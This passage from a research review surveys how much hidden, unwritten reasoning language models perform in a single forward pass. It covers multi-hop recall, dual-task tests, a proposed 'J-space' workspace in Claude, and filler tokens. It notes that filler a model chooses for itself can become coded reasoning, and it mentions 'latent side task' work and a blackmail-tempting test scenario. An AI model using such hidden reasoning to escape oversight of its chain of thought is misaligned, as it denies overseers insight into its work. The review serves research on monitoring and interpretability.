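| The Danube, via the national capital farthest downstream | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, via the longest river through the city | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, via the city of birth | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the beginning of the question got longer, so its answers must have depended on the earlier steps. A model that guessed from the end of the question would do equally well on all four versions. Astra may still have merged some steps, for instance by associating Einstein directly with the Danube. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the samples.

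Broader tests also show a jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning in 50% of attempts, where length is how long the task takes a human. According to Subramani, earlier models reached two or three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra probably reaches 15 to 40 minutes, with especially large gains on tasks that need steps in sequence, including chains of lookups. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

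A time horizon of half an hour doesn't mean Astra can do half an hour of dependent steps in one pass. Subramani thinks the factual questions Astra gets wrong would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes to answer. Many tasks that take people a long time probably contain a lot of work that a model can do in parallel.

The jump is surprising if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist says. One possible reason for the jump is that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once in each pass. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could achieve the same effect. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping.

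But looping may help with chains of facts in a way that ordinary layers don't. Subramani suggests that it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model that ran four layers twice could combine facts that an ordinary eight-layer model could only recall separately. This supports Subramani's idea, because the looped model was no deeper. But both models were tiny, and only a similar comparison at Astra's scale would show how much of the jump comes from looping.

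## Can a model solve two multi-step problems at once?

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but it can work on two unrelated problems at the same time because neither needs the other's result. Suppose a model can apply a function to a number six times in one pass but fails at seven. If it can also do five steps on each of two problems, it does ten steps in total. The longest chain it can complete is still six, so it must have done some of the ten steps in parallel. If it can do only three steps on each problem, the total is still six, and the two problems seem to share a fixed number of steps.

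To get a single answer out of the pass, a test can ask for the sum of the two results, which adds one final step. The graphs that Xu and Sato use have a size (the number of operations) as well as a depth. Writing fᵏ(x) for f applied k times to x, three examples are:

| Problem | Size | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| f⁶(x) | 6 | 6 |
| f³(x) + g²(y) | 6 | 4 |
| f⁵(x) + g⁵(y) | 11 | 6 |

A model whose only limit is a depth of six could solve all three, but one limited to six operations in total would fail on the last.

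### Two permutations in GPT-3.5

In 2024, two researchers ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main task used permutations, which are tables that map each number from 1 to 30 to a different number in the same range. The prompt gave the table for f and asked for something like f(f(f(3))), and the model had to reply with one number. They fine-tuned the model on 900 examples with two to ten steps. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased, and at seven steps it was no better than guessing.

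For the dual task, the prompt gave two tables and asked for a sum such as f²(x) + g²(y). The model did badly, so the researchers cut the tables from 30 numbers to six and trained on every combination of zero, one or two steps for each function. The model then got f(x) + g(y) right almost every time, but it never learned f²(x) + g²(y), despite several more attempts with different training data. That problem has a size of five and a depth of three, so neither a depth limit of six nor a total budget of six operations explains the failure.

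On uneven pairs, the model had some success with f(x) + g²(y) but none with f²(x) + g(y) in several fine-tuning runs, even though the two have the same size and depth. It also did slightly better on f(x) + g²(y) than on the easier x + g²(y), probably because the training data had more examples of the harder problem. The wording of the prompt and the mix of training examples therefore seem to have mattered about as much as the amount of work.

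A second task described a pile of rocks that someone alternately adds to and multiplies. With one pile, the model learned to handle up to five operations. When asked for the total of two piles, it partly learned to handle three operations on one pile and one on the other, or five including the final addition. It may have had slight success with three and two, which would be six operations in total. The researchers didn't count this as evidence of parallel work, because the single-pile problems involved larger numbers. A third task used sequences where each term depends on the two before it, but even the simplest paired versions were too hard for the results to be very informative.

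The same model, GPT-3.5, learned to add about 50 numbers, with no sign of a limit. Much of this work can run in parallel, since 49 additions arranged as a tree have a depth of only six, and attention can combine many positions in a single layer. So GPT-3.5 could do many additions in one pass when the numbers were at separate positions, but it couldn't do two short chains of dependent steps and then add the results.

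### Was the training too weak?

Some readers of the experiment suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service limited the result. They inferred that it adjusts only a small set of extra weights, because its price is low and it doesn't charge for storing a separate copy of the model. That may be enough to bring out an existing skill, but not to teach a new one. DataMUX, by contrast, learned to process 20 blended sentences after much heavier training.

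One reader suggested filling a long prompt with worked examples instead of fine-tuning. If the model learned the task from the prompt, the fine-tuning would be at fault. The researchers had already tried this with 50 examples and tables of six numbers. On a single function, the model got about 60% of two-step problems right, where clever guessing would get 25%, and did poorly on three steps. With two functions, it failed even on f(x) + g(y), which the fine-tuned model had mastered. So fine-tuning clearly helped, but it may not have helped as much as full training would. The researchers say their result describes what GPT-3.5 does with light fine-tuning, not what a model of its size could learn.

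Even full training can fail to find a solution that a network is capable of. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With ordinary training, a two-layer model and a twelve-layer model each got less than 1% right. They learned the digits at either end of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digit pairs. The two-layer model reached 100% when it was instead trained on examples that included the intermediate steps, with a few more steps removed in each round until none were left. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs in parallel at separate token positions, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

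A similar gap exists for long chains. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models several chains of equal length from one starting point. The prompt named the end of one chain, and the model had to give the first node on the way there. Fine-tuned GPT-4o learned chains of up to five steps. Language models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the best of those trained on five steps could do up to eight. With examples in the prompt and reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 reached seven steps. These figures are generous because they count any accuracy detectably above chance. The models could apply a method they had found to longer chains, but they couldn't find the method from long chains alone, where a training example helps only if every step is right.

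Given a prompt with ten such chains, a model can start from the named end and work backward along one chain, so the prompt doesn't test ten computations at once. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer whose attention patterns suggest that it did this.

The sum of two permutations is also all-or-nothing, since the model has to get both chains and the addition right. GPT-3.5's training did include easier combinations, but the model never learned f²(x) + y, one of the intermediate cases, so it had few partial skills that could help it learn the full sum.

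### The cost of combining answers

The addition makes the GPT-3.5 result hard to interpret. The model succeeded with f(x) + g(y), so it could add. But with longer chains, both results have to reach the same position with enough layers left to add them. A model could finish both chains and fail only at the addition, and its answer would look the same as if it had finished neither.

Models lose little accuracy when a prompt contains many problems if they can write a separate answer to each. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, gave seven models, up to GPT-4, between 3 and 100 short texts to classify. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 75.5% for one text at a time. They then asked the models to list the numbers of the texts that belonged to a given class. This requires the same judgements, but accuracy was 32 points lower on average. This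 shows that collecting answers can reduce accuracy much more than producing them does, although the models wrote the lists over several passes, so it doesn't test what a single pass can do.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by giving the second task its own place in the output. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to solve a main problem and also remember three words, count a keyword or do some arithmetic. On maths word problems, average accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.1% with arithmetic and 82.2% with counting, while remembering words made no difference. On analogies, where the models were much weaker, it fell from 45.0% to between 38.5% and 40.8%. These losses are small, but the model gives its two answers in different passes, so it doesn't have to finish both tasks in a single pass.

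### Counting with a second task

The newest models in a dual-task experiment are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far models can count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a". They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity among 205 models was 50 items, and no model exceeded 627.

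Dai and Fan then put a second task before the row of items. In one version, the model followed a chain of words, each pointing to the next, and reported the number attached to the last one. In another, it applied a rule to a grid of digits and reported how many cells would then contain a particular digit. The model replied with two numbers, first the answer to this task and then the count for the row of items. They measured each condition five times.

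The effect was clearest in Claude Sonnet 5. Its capacity fell from about 95 items when it only had to count to about 63 when it also had to follow the pointer chain, or 67% of the original. All five measurements with the chain were between 62 and 64, and the model followed the chain correctly every time. The chain had no clear effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the grid rule reduced Gemini's capacity from 357 to 291, or 81% of the original.

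The result for Gemini is weak. Any text before the row might make counting harder, even if it requires no work. To check this, Dai and Fan used a grid of similar length with its answer printed in the prompt, and this lowered Gemini's capacity to 0.91. The difference between 0.91 and 0.81 could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Gemini's capacity also ranged from 290 to 394 across measurements with no second task, and three of the five measurements with the grid rule were in that range. For Claude Sonnet 5, the printed-answer grid lowered capacity only to 0.93, and the pointer chain's effect was clearly larger (p = 0.001).

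Another apparent effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the measurement. In single measurements, applying a rule to one row of digits seemed to cut capacity to 0.64 in Gemini and 0.72 in Claude. The averages of five measurements were 1.08 for Gemini and 0.92 for Claude.

Doing two tasks at once can also lower accuracy on the second task instead of on the count. With the grid rule as the second task, Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well as it did with the controls but got only 65% of the grids right, even though they were well within the size it could handle alone. A dual-task test therefore has to score both answers.

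None of this evidence is clearly about a single forward pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced a median of about 800 reasoning tokens on the grid prompts, compared with almost none on the controls. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one task after the other. Even without reasoning, the model has already written the first answer by the time it gives the count.

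Reasoning may matter less for the count itself, because the items are identical and a model can't tie a written note to a particular place in the row. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero. The drop in Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore reflect a limit on what the model does without writing it out. But as Dai and Fan acknowledge, the drop doesn't show that the two tasks compete for the same resource.

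Three open models answered immediately, which would have made them a cleaner test, but they got the grid and row rules right in at most 7% of cases, so they had no working second task that could interfere with the count. In two of these models, a control text alone lowered capacity, in one case to 0.52.

### Sums between the words of a sentence

People doing mental arithmetic tend to read less carefully. They are more likely to take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. It inserts sums between the words, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asks yes-or-no questions about the sentence.

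Each model answered the question under three conditions: with the plain sentence, with sums in the sentence to ignore, and with sums to solve first. The second condition separates the effect of extra work from the effect of a garbled sentence. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse on implausible sentences when the sums were present, but solving them made no clear difference, so the garbled sentence explains the result for these four models.

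In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums did widen the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences in four of the six sentence types. The effect was tiny in o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. A small group of people showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower on implausible sentences without sums, 3.5 points lower with sums to ignore, and 6.4 points lower with sums to solve. But only 14 of the 33 participants met the inclusion criteria, too few for a statistical test.

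The models solved the sums before answering the question, so they didn't have to do both in one pass. Two of them, o3-mini and o4-mini, are also reasoning models, which can use many passes before they answer. Emura and Sugawara left out every trial with a wrong sum. This ensures the model did the arithmetic, but it also removes cases where reading the sentence interfered with the sums. The study is better evidence that a second task can change how a model reads than that the model works on both tasks at once.

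### A better test

Nobody appears to have repeated the GPT-3.5 experiment on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can look up two separate facts and add them, as the question about uranium and Euler showed, but each lookup takes only one step. Whether they can combine two answers that each take two or more dependent steps is still an open question.

To isolate the cost of the addition, a researcher could include cases where one or both chains have no steps. Let P(k, m) be the model's accuracy on fᵏ(x) + gᵐ(y). Then P(0, 0) measures addition alone, while P(k, 0) and P(0, m) measure one chain plus the addition. If the chains don't interfere and errors are independent, then, ignoring lucky guesses,

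P(k, m) ≈ P(k, 0) · P(0, m) / P(0, 0).

For example, a model that gets 95% of plain additions right and 80% with either chain alone should get about 67% with both. A result of 20% would show interference that the addition alone can't explain. Every prompt should contain both tables, even when the question uses only one, so that the extra text affects all conditions equally.

The same design can separate retrieval from computation by changing what counts as a step. One version would use lookups in a table in the prompt, another would use facts recalled from the model's weights, and a third would use arithmetic. If a model can run two arithmetic chains but not two chains of facts, retrieval is probably the bottleneck. Pairing two different kinds of chain would also be useful. The researchers who tested GPT-3.5 suggested that two very different tasks might interfere less because they could use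 different parts of the residual stream.

Existing results indicate how hard the problems should be. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro's best scores were 60% on two hops and 34% on three, so two chains of two facts would be hard for it. For arithmetic, *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* finds that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy when answering immediately drops to 50% at about 5.2 operations, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.2 and 3.1 for GPT-4.1. Adding the results of two three-operation expressions gives a problem with a size of seven and a depth of four. If Opus 4.5 got more than half of these problems right, using similarly large numbers, it would be doing more operations than it can do in a single chain.

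The model has to answer without first generating reasoning tokens. Redwood Research used prompts and restricted output formats to prevent reasoning in its tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks. Limiting the answer to one token makes reasoning easier to prevent, but the researcher should still check that the model hasn't used hidden reasoning tokens.

Even a clear success would not show at which token positions the model did the work. If x and y are separate tokens, the model can run one chain at each and combine the results at the end. To rule this out, the prompt could end with a single token such as "47", after an instruction to start f at 4 and g at 7, so that neither chain could start before the last position. The model could still prepare, for instance by computing f² for every entry while it reads the tables. This problem is worse for arithmetic chains, because a model can simplify "add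 3, double, add 1" to 2x + 7 before it sees x.

Activation patching could settle this in an open model. The researcher would replace the model's representation of f(4) at the last position and check whether the sum changes by the right amount, then do the same for g(7). If both replacements work in the same layers, the model is running the two chains in parallel in one vector. If f(4) stops affecting the sum before g(7) appears, the model is probably running them one after the other.

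## How many things can a model hold in mind at once?

When a model gets the sum of two chains wrong, the answer alone can't show whether it lost one chain or only failed at the addition. Another way to measure capacity is to count what a single vector contains partway through the pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) has the most detailed counts so far, mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

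### The J-space

At each layer, the J-lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap. A long enough mixture of them can reproduce any vector, even one with no nameable content. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues allow only short mixtures. They approximate a vector h as

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k·v_k, where no aᵢ is negative.

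Here v₁ to v_k are J-lens directions, and k is usually 25 or less. The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. The same dimensions also carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space isn't a reserved block of dimensions.

An algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates a given vector with a sum of directions, adding them one at a time. The result is a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", with a strength for each. The remainder is the part of the vector outside the J-space.

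Adding directions always improves the fit a little, so the count needs a stopping point. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same procedure with random directions and stopped counting when another J-lens direction improved the fit less than another random one. By this measure, vectors in the first third of the layers contain almost no active J-lens directions. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, the median count is about 25. Together, these directions explain at most 10% more of the variance in the vectors than random directions do.

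As with bridge entities, the J-space part of a concept's vector affects the model's answers more than its share of the variance suggests. In another test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the J-space part, which holds 6% to 7% of the variance, put a new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

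### Oranges and sums behind a copied sentence

The test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting also works with topics. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the J-lens readout across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. So did words about the instruction, such as "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". When the task was the sum, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared at this token before "nine" and "seven".

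In a third version, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage while reading it. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty", so the count seems to have been approximate.

The target tended to appear more often in larger models. For topics and sums, a trial met the generous criterion for success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. Without a relevant instruction, the target almost never did so. The counting task was harder. When a number ranked first in the readout in Opus 4.5, it was the correct line length between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the instruction's wording.

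For topics and sums, naming the target in the prompt brought it to the top in most trials, and asking the model to think about it added only a little. Calling the target irrelevant lowered the rate substantially, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect. In a separate test with 40 forbidden concepts, the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, and the word "damn" did so in 82% of them. Some of what the J-lens finds during copying is therefore probably there because the prompt mentions it.

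The model can't have copied "nine" and "seven" from the instruction to evaluate 3² − 2, because neither word is in it. But the model may have worked them out while reading the prompt, before it began copying. Attention could then have brought "nine" to "ook" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, and the readout would look the same. The model also never had to give the answer, so the test doesn't show that it could use either number. This is good evidence that a vector can carry the results of one task during another, but weaker evidence that the model did the calculation at that position.

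### Six words or a whole category

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity of the J-space at "a few dozen concepts". But the estimate of 25 counts directions, and one idea can use several. "Fake", "fak" and "faker" are separate tokens, so each has its own direction. When Sonnet 4.5 computed 21 as an intermediate result in a sum, the decomposition also included directions for "twent", 26 and 29.

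To count something closer to ideas, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if it ranked in the readout's top 25 words at any of the 14 layers they sampled in the middle band.

In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words the model had already read were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list went on because older words dropped out. At a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two were present. The total across layers can be higher because different layers can represent different words.

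Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few animals, it contained nearly all 80 animals on the list. (It had room for up to 350 words, 25 at each of 14 layers.) The model hadn't read most of those animals yet, so it can't have been remembering them. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, and that this activates the directions for many of its members.

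The old category disappeared quickly when the list moved on to a new one. After eight animals, a single colour word was enough to fill most of the readout with colours. While the category stayed the same, words remained present long after the model had read them, so the change of category must have cleared them rather than the number of tokens since.

After a word drops out of the readout, later positions can still attend to the position where the model read it. The limit of about six words therefore applies to what is active at one position, and the model may remember far more. Human working memory has no such complete record to go back to. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that most estimates put its capacity at only three or four slots.

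Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the workspace comparison. In their first draft, they argued that 25 was probably too high, because many of the active words could describe aspects of a single object or scene. They suggested that the J-space might hold something more like one "state of mind". The lists of unrelated words, which Gurnee and colleagues added later, support Dehaene and Naccache's view.

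The count could also be too low. The J-lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a token, as the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model could be holding several such concepts without raising the count.

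### Two tasks in the same sentence

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether things compete for room in the J-space. People find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once, so if the J-space has a similar bottleneck, two concepts that a model holds in mind together should interfere with each other. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues report a test of this kind, in which the model copied a sentence while concentrating on either two topics (citrus fruits and farm animals) or a topic and an arithmetic problem (citrus fruits and 3² − 2).

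The two topics easily shared token positions. At the token "ook", words for citrus fruits and farm animals alternated in the ranking, while at "on" neither topic appeared. When one topic was in the top ten at a token, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure was 53% when Gurnee and colleagues instead took the second topic's presence from a different prompt, where it was the only thing to think about. Having one topic at a token therefore made little difference to whether the other was there.

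The topic and the sum mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, the readout contained citrus fruits at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". At tokens where one was in the top ten, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The model still completed both tasks in most trials because the sentence gave it several positions to use. But the answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in only 72% of trials when the model also had to think about a topic, compared with 95% when the sum was the only task.

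The sum probably competes with the topic for something in the model itself, not just for places in the readout. Words such as "nine", "answer" and "arithmetic" could push "orange" from tenth place to eleventh without removing it from the vector. But if that were the explanation, two topics should crowd each other out in the same way, and they barely did.

The fall from 95% to 72% measures how often the answer was visible in the readout, which may differ from how often the model could have given it. A stronger test would ask for both the answer and a fruit once the model had finished copying. Giving the model two sums would also be useful, because the appendix pairs a calculation with a topic the model only has to hold, so it doesn't show whether one position can carry two calculations.

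The results only partly match Dehaene and Naccache's prediction that two concepts would interfere. In a later addition to their commentary, they cite the moderate decline on the arithmetic task as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

### Work outside the J-space

In all these tests, the model was also copying a sentence. In the test with forbidden concepts, it copied the sentence perfectly every time. Copying seems to rely little on the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues found other tasks the model can do without it.

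One set of tests used eight passages, including the Spanish one that the model continued in Spanish even after a swap to French. The same swap changed the model's answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when it was asked for "hello" in the passage's language, and from the peseta to the franc when it was asked for the country's currency before the euro. Answers like these followed the swap in essentially every trial. But the model could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

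The swap affected only the question's tokens, so the model could still read the Spanish words in the passage. This may explain part of the difference between the tasks. The model can continue a text by relying directly on the words before it, but to name a currency it must first identify the language or country.

The second set of tests used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to track the length of the current line so that it knows where to break it. Claude did this well, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When asked how many characters the line had, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed this answer to 65. When Claude was asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed its answer from F to S.

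The swap didn't move the line breaks, but this adds little, since there were no active number directions to swap. The absence of numbers is better evidence, because the J-lens could find them as soon as a question required them. When the model was only continuing the text, it probably tracked the length in some other form.

The two parts of a vector can represent different things about the same text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became much more prominent in the J-lens readout. They also took a probe for whether code was really Python and removed its J-space part. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, while real Python code changed it a lot. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

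A single pass can therefore do much more at once than the J-space counts suggest, if most of the work is routine. But "routine" is harder to define. Gurnee and colleagues propose calling a task automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space, so automatic tasks bypass the J-space by definition. They also say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it. Two-step questions need it, and accuracy on them falls to near zero when researchers remove the most active J-lens directions across enough layers.

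### Is it a workspace?

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, although they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their evidence includes the J-space's limited capacity and signs that the network is built to spread J-space content widely. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads specialises in carrying these directions between positions.

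To test what these heads do, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into the model's vectors and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It named the concept in 54% of trials, but in 9% when they switched the heads off. Switching off these heads changed only 5% of the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form a single system. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little contact between the two groups. Items in separate systems wouldn't have to compete for the same capacity. The competition between citrus fruits and the sum is some evidence against complete separation, but it comes from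 one small experiment.

They also point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on what the model says later, which makes it less surprising that these directions influence many parts of the network. Nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space, so it isn't clear what sets its limits.

Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Nanda also isn't convinced of all the finer details of the memory's structure, which include the capacity estimates, and suspects that some won't hold in other models. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the bridge entity worked about as well as swapping the answer, unlike the average result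 in Claude. For now, the figures of 25 directions and six words are best treated as measurements of one model.

A more basic problem is that the J-lens can only find single tokens. In an email scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it finds only "black", and for photosynthesis it finds "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word, then averaged the model's vectors just before it. On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

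A third method trains another model to describe a vector in short phrases. For some buggy code, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake. A J-lens readout could at best list "delete" and "keys" separately. The trained model may have added some of the connection between the words itself. But if the original vector already connected them, counting active words would treat one thought as several and miss how the words combine to describe the bug.

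## Do meaningless extra tokens add room for hidden work?

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, then includes 50 dots before the model has to answer. These dots, called filler tokens, contain no information about the question, but they add 50 token positions to the same forward pass. Attention can move information from the question to these positions, and the position that produces the answer can then read from them.

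The dots add no layers, however. As in any longer prompt, each layer can use only the outputs of the layers below it, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays the same, and the dots add room only for work that can run in parallel.

A fixed row of dots allows the same computation whether the user or the model supplies it. The model runs a new pass for each dot it writes, but this adds no depth, because a token that is always a dot can't carry a result from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. The only other link between passes is the key-value cache, where each layer stores what later positions can read through attention, and a result passed through the cache can reach only higher layers. If the model can choose its filler, it can write "cat" instead of "dog" to pass a result to the first layer of the next pass, so the filler becomes a kind of coded reasoning.

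Complexity theory supports this distinction between width and depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so filler doesn't get them past the limit described earlier. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that filler can help them solve more problems within that limit. To get past it, a model needs more sequential steps, which it can get by looping its layers, as *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains.

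Dots can also be a very poor substitute for written steps. A model can find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by writing a running tally, with about one token per character. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that with dots alone, the number of tokens must grow faster than any power of the string's length. The proof is for simplified transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. Real heads can average over many positions, but in an experiment, dots didn't help a trained transformer handle longer strings either.

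### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more tokens to compute with. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with "..." tokens, up to the length of its longest chain of thought. Accuracy didn't improve on any of eight multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on some.

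But most of these tests left little room for improvement. Real reasoning raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on only one, a set of algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, to determine whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in each digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

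This problem suits filler because the dots can divide up the pairs and process them in parallel. Each dot can add one pair of numbers in one layer and check for a matching third number in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

On lists of 12 numbers, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them, it was right only 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many rounds of training. On lists of six, it could learn the task either way. To check that the model used the dots for useful computation, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

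The model learned this only when half of its training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Dots also didn't help when the written examples used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Most reasoning in ordinary text is like this, so it seemed unlikely that language models would learn the skill on their own.

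### Filler begins to help

Newer models did learn to use meaningless extra tokens. In Greenblatt's tests of chained facts, discussed earlier, some prompts included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions.

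Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting. On fairly easy competition maths, either method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Repetition already helped Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, so this ability existed for more than a year before anyone reported it.

A reader suggested that the filler might simply act as a cue for a more careful answer. Greenblatt varied the prompt's description of the filler and found that the presence of filler mattered but the wording of the description made almost no difference.

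A plausible reason that extra positions help with a chain of three lookups is that a single position often fails at a lookup the model has enough layers for. With 300 more positions, several could run the same lookup or follow up different guesses about the bridge entity, and later layers could use whichever result fits best. Even with filler, no model clearly beat chance on four hops, as expected if the number of layers limits how many lookups the model can chain.

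### What the dots contain

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the internal vectors of Gemini or Claude. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, therefore studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question:

- one fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
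- a letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
- a system of equations with made-up variable names

In one system, bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the model has to give 2 × cad − 29. It has to calculate 100, then 79, then 158, and finally 129.

Filler improved accuracy on every kind of question. The table shows results without filler and with a length that worked well.

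| Question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2's equations were easier than DeepSeek V3's. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the extra positions need information from the question. The effect isn't universal among large models, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

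Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning. Filler helped even when the model wrote it itself. It answered 29% of the equations correctly without filler, 39% after writing 25 dots and 46% after counting to 25.

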